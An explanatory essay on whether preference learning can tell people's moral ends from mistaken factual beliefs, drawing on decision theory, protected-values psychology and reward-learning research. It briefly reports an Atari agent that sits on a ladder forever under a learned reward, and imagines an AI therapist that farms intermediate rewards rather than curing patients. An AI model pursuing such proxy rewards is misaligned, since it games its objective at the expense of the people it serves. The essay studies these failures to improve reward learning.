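# Can preference learning tell moral ends from mistaken beliefs about means?

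## Ends, means and values that people will not trade

Preference learning is a family of statistical methods that infer what people value from their choices, rankings or ratings. Psychologists use it to study judgment, recommendation services use it to predict what customers will like, and AI developers use it to train language models to give answers people prefer. But people can make the same choice for different reasons. One person votes against legal payment for kidneys because she objects to the sale of organs as such, which is a moral end. Her neighbour votes the same way because he expects payment to draw poor people into selling. That is a factual belief about means, which may be wrong, and he would vote the other way if he stopped believing it. Some opponents also say that no benefit, however large, would change their minds, and this refusal to trade is distinct from both the moral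 end and the factual belief.

### How preference learning works

In the most common set-up, a person sees two options and picks one. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the resulting data as triplets of a context, the preferred option and the rejected one. The format is popular because people find it far easier to choose between two options than to give each a calibrated score.

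The predominant way to turn such comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives every option a score *s* and makes the chance of choosing A over B depend on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Suppose a respondent's score is 2 for a ban on kidney payments and 0 for legal payment. The gap is 2, so the model's predicted probability that she picks the ban is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Equal scores would give 0.5. Scores of 102 and 100 would also give 0.88, because the formula uses only the gap. As Pukdee and colleagues point out, comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to an added constant.

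In fitting, an algorithm works backwards from the observed choices, searching for the scores that make those choices most probable. AI developers call the fitted function a reward model. It is typically a language model with its final layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for each answer.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this approach: preferences are transitive, one number per option determines them, only differences in that number count, and who judges does not matter. The guide adds that real data often violate these assumptions. The single number causes trouble with moral choices because a low score for legal payment, for example, shows that a person disfavours it but not why.

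### Ends and means

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake. An instrumental value is something a person values because they believe it leads to something else they value. Philosophers more often call terminal values "intrinsic", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the idea by asking repeatedly why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is perhaps good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the chain has to reach something that is good in its own right, from which everything earlier in the chain derives its goodness. The encyclopedia entry is about what really is good, whereas preference learning aims only to find out where a given person's chain stops.

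The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, put the distinction into the terms of decision theory. A decision-maker has a utility function *U*, which gives a number to each outcome, and a set of beliefs *P* about how likely each outcome is after each action. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum over outcomes *o*:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} U(o)\, P(o \mid a)$$

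Yudkowsky gives the example of a person whose sister has pneumonia. The person assigns utility 1 to her survival and 0 to her death, and expects her to live with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. Giving the drug therefore has an expected utility of 0.9, and withholding it 0.3. If the person believed that penicillin causes pneumonia, the two probabilities would be swapped, and the person would fight to keep the drug away from her despite loving her just as much. Terminal values are part of the utility function *U*, but the value of penicillin also depends on the probabilities *P*, so it changes with the person's beliefs even when *U* stays fixed.

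Ordinary speech blurs the difference between ends and means, since "I want to save my sister" and "I want to give her penicillin" use the same verb. Yudkowsky suspected that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" also feel like the same kind of conviction to the people who hold them. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment to notice that reducing crime is itself a means to human lives and happiness. A person's own report of which values are ends is therefore useful but fallible evidence.

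### Values that resist trade-offs

Economists who wanted to price things that have no market, such as a nature reserve, used to ask people how large a tax cut would compensate them for losing it. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues recount in *Attending to Moral Values* that researchers first encountered protected values this way, when some respondents answered that no amount would be enough. These respondents saw the money as a bribe and refused it on moral grounds.

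In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) defined protected values as those that "resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic values". They proposed that these values come from rules about action, so people who hold them object to taking part in a transaction, not only to its results. In the usual test, respondents read about a harm, such as the felling of old-growth forest, and say that they do not oppose it, that it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or that it is unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. Those who give the last answer count as holding a protected value. About a third of the Northwestern University undergraduates studied by Iliev and colleagues gave that answer about abortion.

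In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) defined "sacred values" by how a community, rather than an individual, treats them. A value is sacred when a moral community treats it as having "infinite or transcendental significance" that rules out comparison with ordinary goods. They distinguished such values from goods that are merely hard to compare, writing that with sacred values "to compare is to destroy". Shoppers compare apples and oranges without shame, but someone who names any price for a friendship has already failed as a friend.

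This research also distinguishes taboo trade-offs from tragic ones. A taboo trade-off sets a protected value against money or another ordinary good, as when a hospital administrator weighs a boy's life against a million dollars for the hospital. A tragic trade-off sets one protected value against another, as when the administrator can save only one of two boys. People tolerate tragic choices much better than taboo ones. So a person who holds a protected value will refuse to trade it for ordinary goods, but we can't infer from this how they will choose when two protected values conflict.

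Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, translated "no matter how great the benefits" into economics as an infinite rate of substitution, meaning that no amount of money makes up for any loss of the protected good. Nobody behaves this way. In an example from Iliev and colleagues, a parent who gave infinite weight to a child's safety would break into a closed drugstore for a thermometer. Tetlock and colleagues accordingly stressed that a sacred value is an expressed preference, which people's actual choices may contradict. The working definition of a protected value is therefore one that its holder says may not be traded for any amount of some other good. Baron and Leshner saw no reason to dismiss such statements because behaviour falls short of them, since people who break a rule they believe in may regret the act and still believe in the rule.

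### Four people who reject payment for kidneys

People will trade some of their ends and refuse to trade some of their means. If saving the sister would also cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, Yudkowsky would weep and withhold the penicillin. Her life is still an end for him, but he would give it up to prevent something worse. Baron and Leshner recall an argument, made by utilitarian philosophers since Mill, for an absolute rule that is justified entirely by its consequences. Political terrorists almost always believe that their act serves the greater good, and in hindsight almost none have been right, so it is better never to commit terrorism, even when it seems worth it.

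We can ask two separate questions about any refusal, and their answers combine in four ways. The four imaginary people below all reject legal payment for kidneys.

| | Would accept a large enough benefit | Refuses at any price |
|---|---|---|
| **Objects to what payment leads to** | **Ana** fears that payment exploits the poor | **Dov** is certain that payment destroys voluntary donation |
| **Objects to payment in itself** | **Ben** dislikes the sale of organs as such | **Carla** holds that organs must never be for sale |

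Their reasons are the standard ones. In *Human organ and tissue transplantation* (2008), the World Health Organization (WHO) called for a ban on buying and selling organs, while allowing donors to recover their expenses and lost income. In its commentary, the WHO argues that payment is likely to take unfair advantage of the poorest, which is Ana's worry, and that it undermines altruistic donation, which is Dov's. The WHO adds that payment conveys the idea that some people lack dignity and are objects for others to use, which is close to what Ben and Carla feel. *Supporting Financial Neutrality in Donation of Organs, Cells, and Tissues* (2024) still describes avoiding financial gain from the human body as an international ethical standard. A person could support the ban for any one of these reasons or for several.

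Surveys suggest that objections like Ben's and Carla's are common. Leider and Roth (2010) found in *Kidneys For Sale* that among Americans who oppose compensation, general disapproval of certain kinds of transaction matters at least as much as more specific concerns. Elias, Lacetera and Macis surveyed 2,666 American residents in *Paying for Kidneys?* and found that many supported or opposed payment regardless of how many more transplants it would produce. Neither finding is enough to place a particular respondent in the table.

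Suppose Ana and Ben both score the ban at 0 and the benefit of extra transplants at 6. Ana counts exploitation as a loss of 10 and thinks it 80% likely, so her expected loss is 8. Ben makes no such forecast but counts the sale itself as a loss of 8. Legal payment therefore scores −2 for both. The gap is again 2, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that each picks the ban 88 times in 100. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data determine it in principle, so that no rival explanation fits equally well. The split between Ana's belief and her values is not identifiable from these votes, and the same problem arises well beyond this example.

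Offering more does not help to tell the two apart. If the benefit rises from 6 to 10, payment scores +2 for both Ana and Ben, and each picks the ban only 12 times in 100. This is a price question, which varies the offer and keeps the facts fixed. A fact question varies the facts and keeps the offer fixed. Suppose the benefit is still 6, but safeguards cut the chance of exploitation to 10%, and Ana and Ben both believe this. Ana's expected loss falls to 1, payment scores +5 for her, and she picks the ban less than once in 100. Ben picks the ban as often as he did without the safeguards.

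Price questions separate Ana and Ben from Carla and Dov, while fact questions separate Ana and Dov from Ben and Carla. Finding out which of the four a person resembles takes both kinds of question.

Dov is the least familiar of them. He would give the same answer as Carla to the three-answer question, but the value he will not trade is the practice of giving organs freely. He refuses payment absolutely because he never doubts that it would displace free donation. If he were convinced that paid and unpaid donation can coexist, he would have no objection left. Baron and Leshner would not count his stand on payment as a true protected value. They offered respondents a similar answer, that great enough benefits are imaginable but never occur in the real world, and reasoned that a person who gives it should in principle yield to a real counterexample. Their 50 respondents, most of them students,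 gave that answer in 7% of cases, and in 38% they said they could not imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable. In that small sample, answers like Dov's were less common than answers like Carla's, but a learner that treated every absolute refusal like Carla's would still misread some people.

The misreading matters because the learner's model will guide decisions in situations the person never saw. If the learner records Ana's refusal as a terminal value, it will keep opposing payment on her behalf even after the exploitation she feared has become impossible. The opposite mistake is to treat Ben or Carla as misinformed, show them evidence about safeguards, and attribute their continued refusal to stubbornness. Philosophers use the term informed preference for what a person would prefer if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Ana's and Dov's informed preferences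 may differ from their present votes, depending on the facts. Ben and Carla made no factual claim about payment that evidence could correct.

### A taste and a taboo

In *The heterogeneity of human value types*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022) complained that researchers who want AI to follow human values rely too heavily on utility theory. Miller wrote that the standard theory makes no fundamental distinction between a consumer's liking for one flavour of jelly bean and a Muslim's sacred taboo against pork. The theory also does poorly at distinguishing people who are vegan for their health from those who are vegan for ethical reasons or because of an allergy.

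Miller's examples mix the two distinctions in the table. A fondness for a flavour and a religious taboo may both be ends, but they differ in how much it would take to make someone give them up. The vegans differ in their reasons for avoiding meat, so good evidence that meat is harmless to eat would persuade the health vegan to eat it again but not the ethical vegan.

The point about vegans is too strong as a charge against utility theory itself. Yudkowsky's version keeps beliefs and utilities in separate functions, so it can represent one vegan who expects meat to make her ill and another who minds the death of the animal. The point does hold against fitting a single score to choices, because both women then get the same low score for steak. The pork taboo is harder for utility theory to accommodate. If every outcome has an ordinary finite utility and the benefits offered for eating pork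 can grow without limit, some offer must be large enough to outweigh the taboo.

Even when an AI knows how much weight each preference carries, knowing the preference's type can help it generalise. Miller imagined a working mother who tells a household AI that she likes chocolate croissants, her baby's safety and Mass on Sundays. Knowing which of these is a food preference and which is a religious commitment helps the AI most with trade-offs, because people compromise easily on hotels and films but hardly at all on wedding vows. Miller conceded that a powerful enough algorithm, given every book, purchase, sermon and election vote on record, could probably work out the types unaided, and mainly doubted that anyone could check the result. But books and sermons often include people's reasons, so an algorithm that succeeded with that material would not have learned the types from choices alone.

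## Why choices alone mix beliefs with values

### One score, several explanations

In the kidney example, Ana feared exploitation and Ben disliked the sale itself, yet they voted the same way. Suppose legal payment brings a benefit of 4 from extra transplants, and both count the exploitation of poor sellers as a loss of 10. Ana thinks exploitation is 90% likely and objects to nothing else, so payment scores 4 − 9 = −5 for her. Ben thinks exploitation is only 10% likely but also counts the sale itself as a loss of 8, so payment scores 4 − 1 − 8 = −5 for him.

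The ban scores 0 for both, so the gap is 5, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that each picks the ban about 993 times in 1,000. Collecting more votes would measure the gap more precisely, but Ana's and Ben's votes would stay statistically identical. New facts would separate them again. If a well-run trial convinced both that the chance of exploitation is 10%, Ana's score would rise to +3, while Ben's would stay at −5 because he already believed this.

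Write *b* for the benefit, *p* for the believed chance of exploitation, *c* for the loss it would cause and *k* for the objection to the sale itself. Then

$$\text{score} = b - pc - k$$

With *b* at 4, a score of −5 means only that *pc* + *k* = 9. For Ana, this sum is 0.9 × 10 + 0, and for Ben it is 0.1 × 10 + 8. Given how each person's score changes with *p*, a learner could separate the terms, because *c* is the rate at which the score falls as *p* rises, and *b* − *k* is the score when *p* is zero.

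| Believed chance of exploitation | Ana's score for payment | Ben's score for payment |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −5 | −13 |
| 50% | −1 | −9 |
| 10% | +3 | −5 |
| 0% | +4 | −4 |

Ben's score is 8 below Ana's in every row, and that difference represents his moral objection. But the learner observes Ana at 90% and Ben at 10%, and a vote doesn't show which row it came from.

Ana's own objection is also ambiguous. She would also score payment at −5 if she thought exploitation 30% likely and counted it as a loss of 30. Either way, she objects only to what payment leads to, but how much evidence it would take to change her mind depends on how bad she thinks exploitation is. If she came to think exploitation was 20% likely, she would support payment (+2) if she counted exploitation as a loss of 10, but still oppose it (−2) if she counted it as a loss of 30.

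### When the worth of an outcome depends on the state of the world

Economists ran into this ambiguity while trying to measure beliefs. The traditional method, which Leonard Savage axiomatized in 1954, is to watch how people bet. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than $100 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. This inference assumes that $100 is worth the same to her in either weather. The assumption fails when she has what economists call state-dependent utility, meaning that the worth of an outcome depends on which state of the world occurs.

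Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, her indifference implies that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her in that case, the same indifference implies a 75% chance, and if it is worth nine times as much, 50%.

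The general result is short. Expected utility is still a sum of probabilities times utilities, but the utility *u* of what an action *f* yields now depends on the state *s*, which has probability *μ(s)*:

$$\sum_{s} \mu(s)\, u_s(f_s)$$

If we replace her beliefs with any other probabilities *μ̃(s)* that give every state a positive probability, and multiply her utility in each state by *μ(s)/μ̃(s)*, every product of probability and utility in the sum stays the same, so every choice does too. Even a complete record of what she would choose among all possible actions fits both the original beliefs and utilities and the altered ones.

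Payment is worth 4 − 10 = −6 to Ana if exploitation happens and 4 if it doesn't. She thinks exploitation is 90% likely, so her expected utility from payment is 0.9 × −6 + 0.1 × 4 = −5. Rescaling gives a rival account in which she thinks the odds are even and her utilities are −10.8 and 0.8, which also average to −5. In that account, the extra transplants are worth 7.2 to her if sellers are exploited and only 0.8 if they are not. An economist can rule out the rival account by assuming that a transplant is worth the same to her in both cases, but that assumption doesn't come from her votes. It may also be false, since she might well feel that exploitation taints the transplants it makes possible.

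The most famous version of the problem comes from letters between Savage and the economist Robert Aumann. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), Baccelli develops it as the case of Mr. Smith, a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. A decision theorist tries to infer his expert opinion of her chances from his bets. Suppose he privately puts them at 50%. If he would enjoy everything half as much without her, he bets like a man who values money the same either way and gives her a two-thirds chance of survival. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he bets as though her death were impossible. In both cases his bets satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so the observer can't tell from them that the inferred belief is wrong. Savage conceded that the problem was serious but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

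This difficulty seems especially likely to arise with moral questions, because people who care about an outcome seldom value winning money equally whether or not that outcome happens. Baccelli describes a political expert who is sure that a candidate will win but considers his victory so disastrous that no prize would be worth anything to her afterwards. Her bets would therefore suggest that she expects him to lose.

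Economists have since found ways around the problem, but all of them need more than ordinary choices at fixed beliefs. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, proposed axioms that let an observer derive probabilities and utilities together. The observer must also know what the person would prefer under a hypothetical set of probabilities, and these preferences must be consistent with the person's actual ones. Because the hypothetical probabilities are chosen arbitrarily, the system does not guarantee a unique answer, as Karni and Mongin (2000) point out in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*. A related system by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one.

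In the Karni–Schmeidler version, Mr. Smith compares gambles over combined outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded", with the odds stated in the question. His answers don't depend on his own forecast, so they measure only his utilities, which can then be used to infer his beliefs from his ordinary bets. Asking Ana whether she would support payment if exploitation were only 10% likely works in the same way. Baccelli objects that nobody can observe a person choosing with beliefs the person does not hold. He concludes that "preferences need to extend beyond choices" if they are to identify beliefs.

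Tsakas prefers to use only real choices and add a second uncertain event, a proxy, that the person does not care about once the main event is settled. In his example, the paralyzed husband joins a drug trial and has a 50% chance of receiving the drug instead of a placebo. His wife cares whether he recovers but, in either case, does not care which pill he took. Her bets on the pill, made separately for recovery and continued paralysis, therefore reflect only her beliefs.

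Suppose those bets show that she puts the chance he had the drug at 60% if he recovers and 20% if he does not. If her overall probability of recovery is *x*, then 0.6*x* + 0.2(1 − *x*) must equal the known 50%, so *x* is 75%. Bayes' rule then gives her probability of recovery on the placebo, 0.75 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 60%, which is what she would have believed without the trial. The method still assumes that she cares about the drug only because of its effect on his recovery, but that is far easier to defend than the claim that she doesn't care whether he recovers. The assumption would fail if the drug had unpleasant side effects.

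Another approach changes what people know. In *Bayesian Identification*, Lu (2019) proves that an observer can recover both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often people choose each option under two information treatments, one strictly more informative than the other. Tsakas considers this very promising but notes that it may need a large dataset because it relies on choice frequencies. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) argues against the view, held by some economists, that the problem is solvable only when the chooser can influence the uncertain event. That condition would exclude most survey respondents.

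### When the chooser may be irrational

All of this work on bets assumes that people consistently choose whatever has the highest expected utility given their own beliefs and values. But people forget, procrastinate and misjudge. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a learner can infer without assuming anything about how rational the person is.

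Their setting is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system watches a person act and infers what the person wants. They describe the person by a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains the person's rationality, biases and errors, including false beliefs. Ana's forecast about exploitation is therefore part of her planner, while Ben's objection to the sale is part of his reward function. The system knows the person's policy *π*, which specifies exactly what the person would do in every situation, and must find a planner and reward function for which *p(R)* = *π*.

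Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed behaviour. Ana's votes are thus compatible with a strong desire for legal kidney sales, provided that she is very bad at voting for what she wants. Observing her further cannot help, because the learner already predicts her behaviour perfectly.

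They also draw on a result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the gap between the reward a policy earns and the most it could have earned. Whatever the learner does on the person's behalf, it cannot rule out a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. This result covers the worst case and does not establish how plausible that reward function is.

When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference is not enough to infer what a person wants from what they do. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. One possible explanation is that the person wants nothing and acts purely by rote. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what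 they do. Both are useless to a system meant to help the person, but they are easy to build from a description of the behaviour, so in any reasonable programming language they are nearly as short as the shortest explanation available.

Every sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has an opposite that predicts the same behaviour. The opposite explanation reverses the person's desires and also reverses the planner, which turns desires into actions, so that the planner pursues the opposite of what it is given. The reversal adds only a few symbols to the program, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person who wants fewer deaths and pursues that aim fairly well from one who wants more deaths and pursues that aim very badly.

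The argument about mirror images works whatever the true explanation is. But a preference for simplicity would steer a learner away from the true explanation and towards the useless ones only if the true one is noticeably more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is. They point out that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the shift seems to have been larger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person. And nobody has yet found a simple method for inferring desires from behaviour.

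These are good reasons to think that the true explanation is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might simulate the person's actual desires and biases. The useless explanations would then have to contain the true one, so they would be slightly longer. Even so, they would remain possible. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a rival three bits longer than the true explanation starts out one-eighth as probable. Further observations never change that ratio, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

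According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they routinely judge one another's motives and often agree. The learner needs them even when the questions vary the facts. When Ana drops her opposition after learning that exploitation is rare, we can conclude that exploitation was her reason only if we assume that she votes roughly in line with her aims and beliefs. Few people would dispute that assumption, and it is much weaker than assuming perfect rationality.

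### When a reward model stores means as ends

Common methods for training AI systems on human preferences assume that people choose, with some random error, whichever option contains more reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, examine what happens when people also consider what an option will lead to. In their opening example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but eats them for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

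They write *r* for the reward a person gets from being in a state, which expresses terminal goals only. The value function *V\** gives the total future reward that a person can expect from that state by acting as well as possible, measured relative to the long-run average. A state may have a low reward and a high value, as a dentist's waiting room does. A learned reward function *r̂* conflates the two if, after shifting and rescaling, it is a weighted average of them:

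$$c\,\hat{r} + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_{*}$$

Here *c* is a positive scaling factor and *k* is a constant. Neither changes which behaviour *r̂* favours. *β* is the degree of conflation, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. When *β* is 1, the learner treats the value function as the reward.

Standard reward learning can mistake a person's value function for their reward function. Suppose a person compares a step from state *S* to state *A* with a step from *S* to state *B*. A person who looks ahead judges each step by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward at *S* plus the value of the state the step leads to. The reward at *S* is the same for both steps, so it cancels and the choice depends on *V(A)* − *V(B)*. The standard method assumes that only rewards matter, so it records this difference as *r̂(A)* − *r̂(B)*. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and comparisons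 that link all the states to one another, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

The proof works for whatever values the person assigns to the states, even if the forecasts behind them are wrong. Ana's −5 for legal payment is one of these values, and the standard method would store it as a reward. If her forecast of exploitation is wrong, the learned reward will include that error.

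Marklund and colleagues constructed an example with three states in which a reward function that credits useful steps leads to the worst possible outcome. Such a function might seem fairly harmless, because programmers often give a learning system extra reward for intermediate steps to speed up training, and the credit might simply guide the system along the route a person would take.

The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal a reward of −1 and the terminal goal a large reward *M*. In the first two states, the agent can stay or try to move on. An attempt succeeds with a small probability *ε* from the common state and always succeeds from the instrumental goal. After one step at the terminal goal, the agent returns to the common state. The best policy is to always try to move on. The worst is to move to the instrumental goal and stay there, collecting −1 at every step.

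The diagrams use *M* = 20 and *ε* = 1/15. An agent that always moves on then spends 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each of the others, so its average reward is (−1 + 20)/17, or about 1.1. The formulas give the following values, with the common state set to zero.

| State | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 |

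The instrumental goal has nearly the same value as the terminal goal because it is one step away. An agent that treats these values as rewards expects to average 16.8 by staying at the instrumental goal, but only (16.8 + 18.9)/17, or about 2.1, by always moving on. So it stays, and its true average reward is −1. The agent can fail this way without any mistaken belief, because the values in the table are correct forecasts for someone who goes on to the terminal goal.

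Partial conflation can have the same effect. With these numbers, an agent whose reward function is 10% value and 90% reward still behaves correctly, but at 15% value it stays at the instrumental goal. The tipping point is about 13%, and it falls towards zero as the terminal goal becomes more rewarding and harder to reach. The paper's main theorem is that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, a large enough *M* and a small enough *ε* produce the worst possible policy. For 10% conflation, the proof guarantees failure when *M* is above 900 and *ε* is below 1/30, though far less extreme values may also cause it.

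When conflation is complete, the requirements are much weaker. If *ε* is 1/15, any *M* above about 1.08 is enough. The requirements become stricter when the terminal goal is easy to revisit. If *ε* is 0.9, *M* must exceed about 14. According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when high-reward states are hard to visit often and the agent can often visit some high-value states whose reward is well below average.

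An agent can learn something other than the reward and still behave well. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues on the optimal advantage function, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one available. This function also depends on what the person expects to happen afterwards, but an agent that maximises it exactly still behaves optimally. In their experiments, agents did poorly when the learned function only approximated it.

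The main theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general version to future work. They think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value. The result for one-step comparisons also changes for longer sequences, where the method recovers some mixture of reward and value. They still expect anticipated rewards to heavily influence learned reward functions in practice.

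Their evidence for this comes from video games. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge using a learned reward function. The agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key to complete the level, which ended the game. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. This case has both of the vulnerable properties, since the agent can reach the goal only once but can stay on the ladder without limit.

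Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns its reward function from choices between transcripts of professional sessions. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for increasingly long periods. If the learned reward credits each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the AI therapist gets the most reward by prompting short successes forever. A provider who noticed could correct that behaviour, but the system might then pursue some other intermediate step.

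## Models that estimate what the chooser believes

A standard reward model has no separate term for what a person expects, so it stores those expectations as rewards. The natural repair is to add such a term. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a model that does this and compares it with two older ones. In all three, a person watches two clips, such as a robot making a few moves, and picks the better one. Each clip is a partial trajectory, a finite sequence of states and actions. The models all use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn scores into choice probabilities, and differ only in how they score a clip.

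### Three ways to score a clip

The partial return is the total reward *r* collected during the clip, from its first state to its last state *s_T*:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)$$

Most work on learning from human feedback uses this score, which ignores everything that might happen after the clip stops.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed scoring the quality of each action instead. Let *Q\*(s, a)* be the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible from then on, and let *V\*(s)* be the total to expect if that action is also the best one. The cumulative advantage adds up the differences:

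$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ Q_*(s_t, a_t) - V_*(s_t) \right]$$

Each term is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Knox and colleagues use the same quantity with its sign reversed and call it regret.

Marklund and Van Roy's own score is the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the value that the person places on the final state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

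Here *V* has no star because it stands for whatever the person expects, whether or not the expectation is correct.

Their example is a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. It stands in the second of seven cells in a row, the treasure is in the seventh, and each move gives a reward of −1. In clip A the robot moves one cell left, and in clip B it moves two cells right. One person thinks the left edge is a dead end, while another thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, in the treasure's cell. The three scores below leave out the treasure's own reward, which is the same on every route.

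| Score | Dead end: A | Dead end: B | Wraps around: A | Wraps around: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | −7 | −5 | −2 | −5 |

Partial return favours A for both people, although the one who expects a dead end would sensibly pick B. The other two scores predict that each person picks the clip that makes sense given their belief. These two scores also predict the same probabilities, because both give a gap between A and B of 2 for one person and 3 for the other.

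However, cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return lead a learner to different conclusions. Suppose the person picks A because they think the edge wraps around, when it is actually a dead end. A learner that uses cumulative advantage calculates *Q\** and *V\** from the real grid and assumes that the person does too. Moving left is a waste on the real grid, so the learner concludes that the person finds something rewarding at the left edge. A learner that uses bootstrapped return can give the left cell a high value and leave its reward at −1. The robot can then keep the rewards, discard the person's cell values and plan its route with its own correct map.

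Knox and colleagues found evidence that people comparing clips consider what could happen after a clip ends. They taught Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a delivery task on a grid, then asked them to compare clips. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than partial return did, and the reward functions learned with the regret model led to better behaviour. They also proved that, with unlimited data, the regret model recovers a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

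Partial return has no such guarantee. In one counterexample, a gamble has equal chances of a win and a loss of 10, and a safe option yields 0. Someone who compares outcomes without error ranks the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking if the win is worth 11 and not if it is worth 9, so these choices don't reveal whether the person would want the gamble.

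Knox and colleagues' proof assumes that people can recognise the best action when they see it. They acknowledge that this is less true where people lack expertise. It is also a poor assumption for a learner meant to detect whether someone's moral position rests on a factual mistake.

### What the alignment theorem proves

Marklund and Van Roy derive the bootstrapped return from two axioms. The reward axiom requires that we can assign a real number, the reward, to every combination of state and action so that the person always prefers the gamble over complete, endless futures with the higher expected total reward. Because these totals can be infinite, the comparison discounts later rewards and then lets the discount shrink to zero.

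Under the alignment axiom, a person prefers one clip to another exactly when they would prefer the futures they believe follow the first to those they believe follow the second. Their beliefs about how events continue after a clip stops can be completely wrong, but must be the same for every clip. These beliefs must also imply that the events in a clip have only passing effects and do not change how often each state occurs in the long run.

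Marklund and Van Roy prove from these axioms that some reward function and value function together reproduce all the person's preferences between clips. They also prove that the reward function in any such pair correctly ranks gambles over complete futures. A learner that has matched every preference between clips has therefore found the person's goals, even if the person is badly wrong about how the world works.

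Ana's and Ben's votes fit several mixtures of beliefs and values, but the theorem avoids this ambiguity because it uses much richer data. Rewards add up over the whole clip, while value counts only once, at the end. If one clip spends one step in a state and another spends two, both end in the same state. Its value therefore cancels, and the person's preference depends only on the reward for the extra step. A vote on legal payment is a single comparison between options with different endings, so it reveals only the sum of reward and value.

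The bootstrapped model also works if people choose by partial return, because the learner can set every value to zero. All three models fail if people choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs. In that case the person's idea of which actions are sensible already contains the error, and the learner records it as reward.

We don't know how well either description fits real people. In a deterministic environment, regret is the value of the starting state minus the bootstrapped return, so the two models make different predictions only when the clips start in different states. The workers' choices count against partial return, but Knox and colleagues had taught those workers the task, so we can learn little from the data about people with false beliefs.

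### Two simulated people with one goal

Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on a 5-by-5 grid. Two simulated people both want a robot to go to the top right corner and stay there, so the reward is 1 in that cell and 0 everywhere else. Both expect the robot to make progress towards the goal 90% of the time and stay put otherwise. But one thinks the robot can pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. That person places a high value on all the corners, believing each is a short trip from the goal.

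Each simulated person compared pairs of short random walks. To make the task harder, Marklund and Van Roy removed every pair in which both walks ended in the same cell. The learner fitted a reward and a value for each of the 25 cells. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error in the rewards to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. It recovered the same goal from both people, although they had made different choices.

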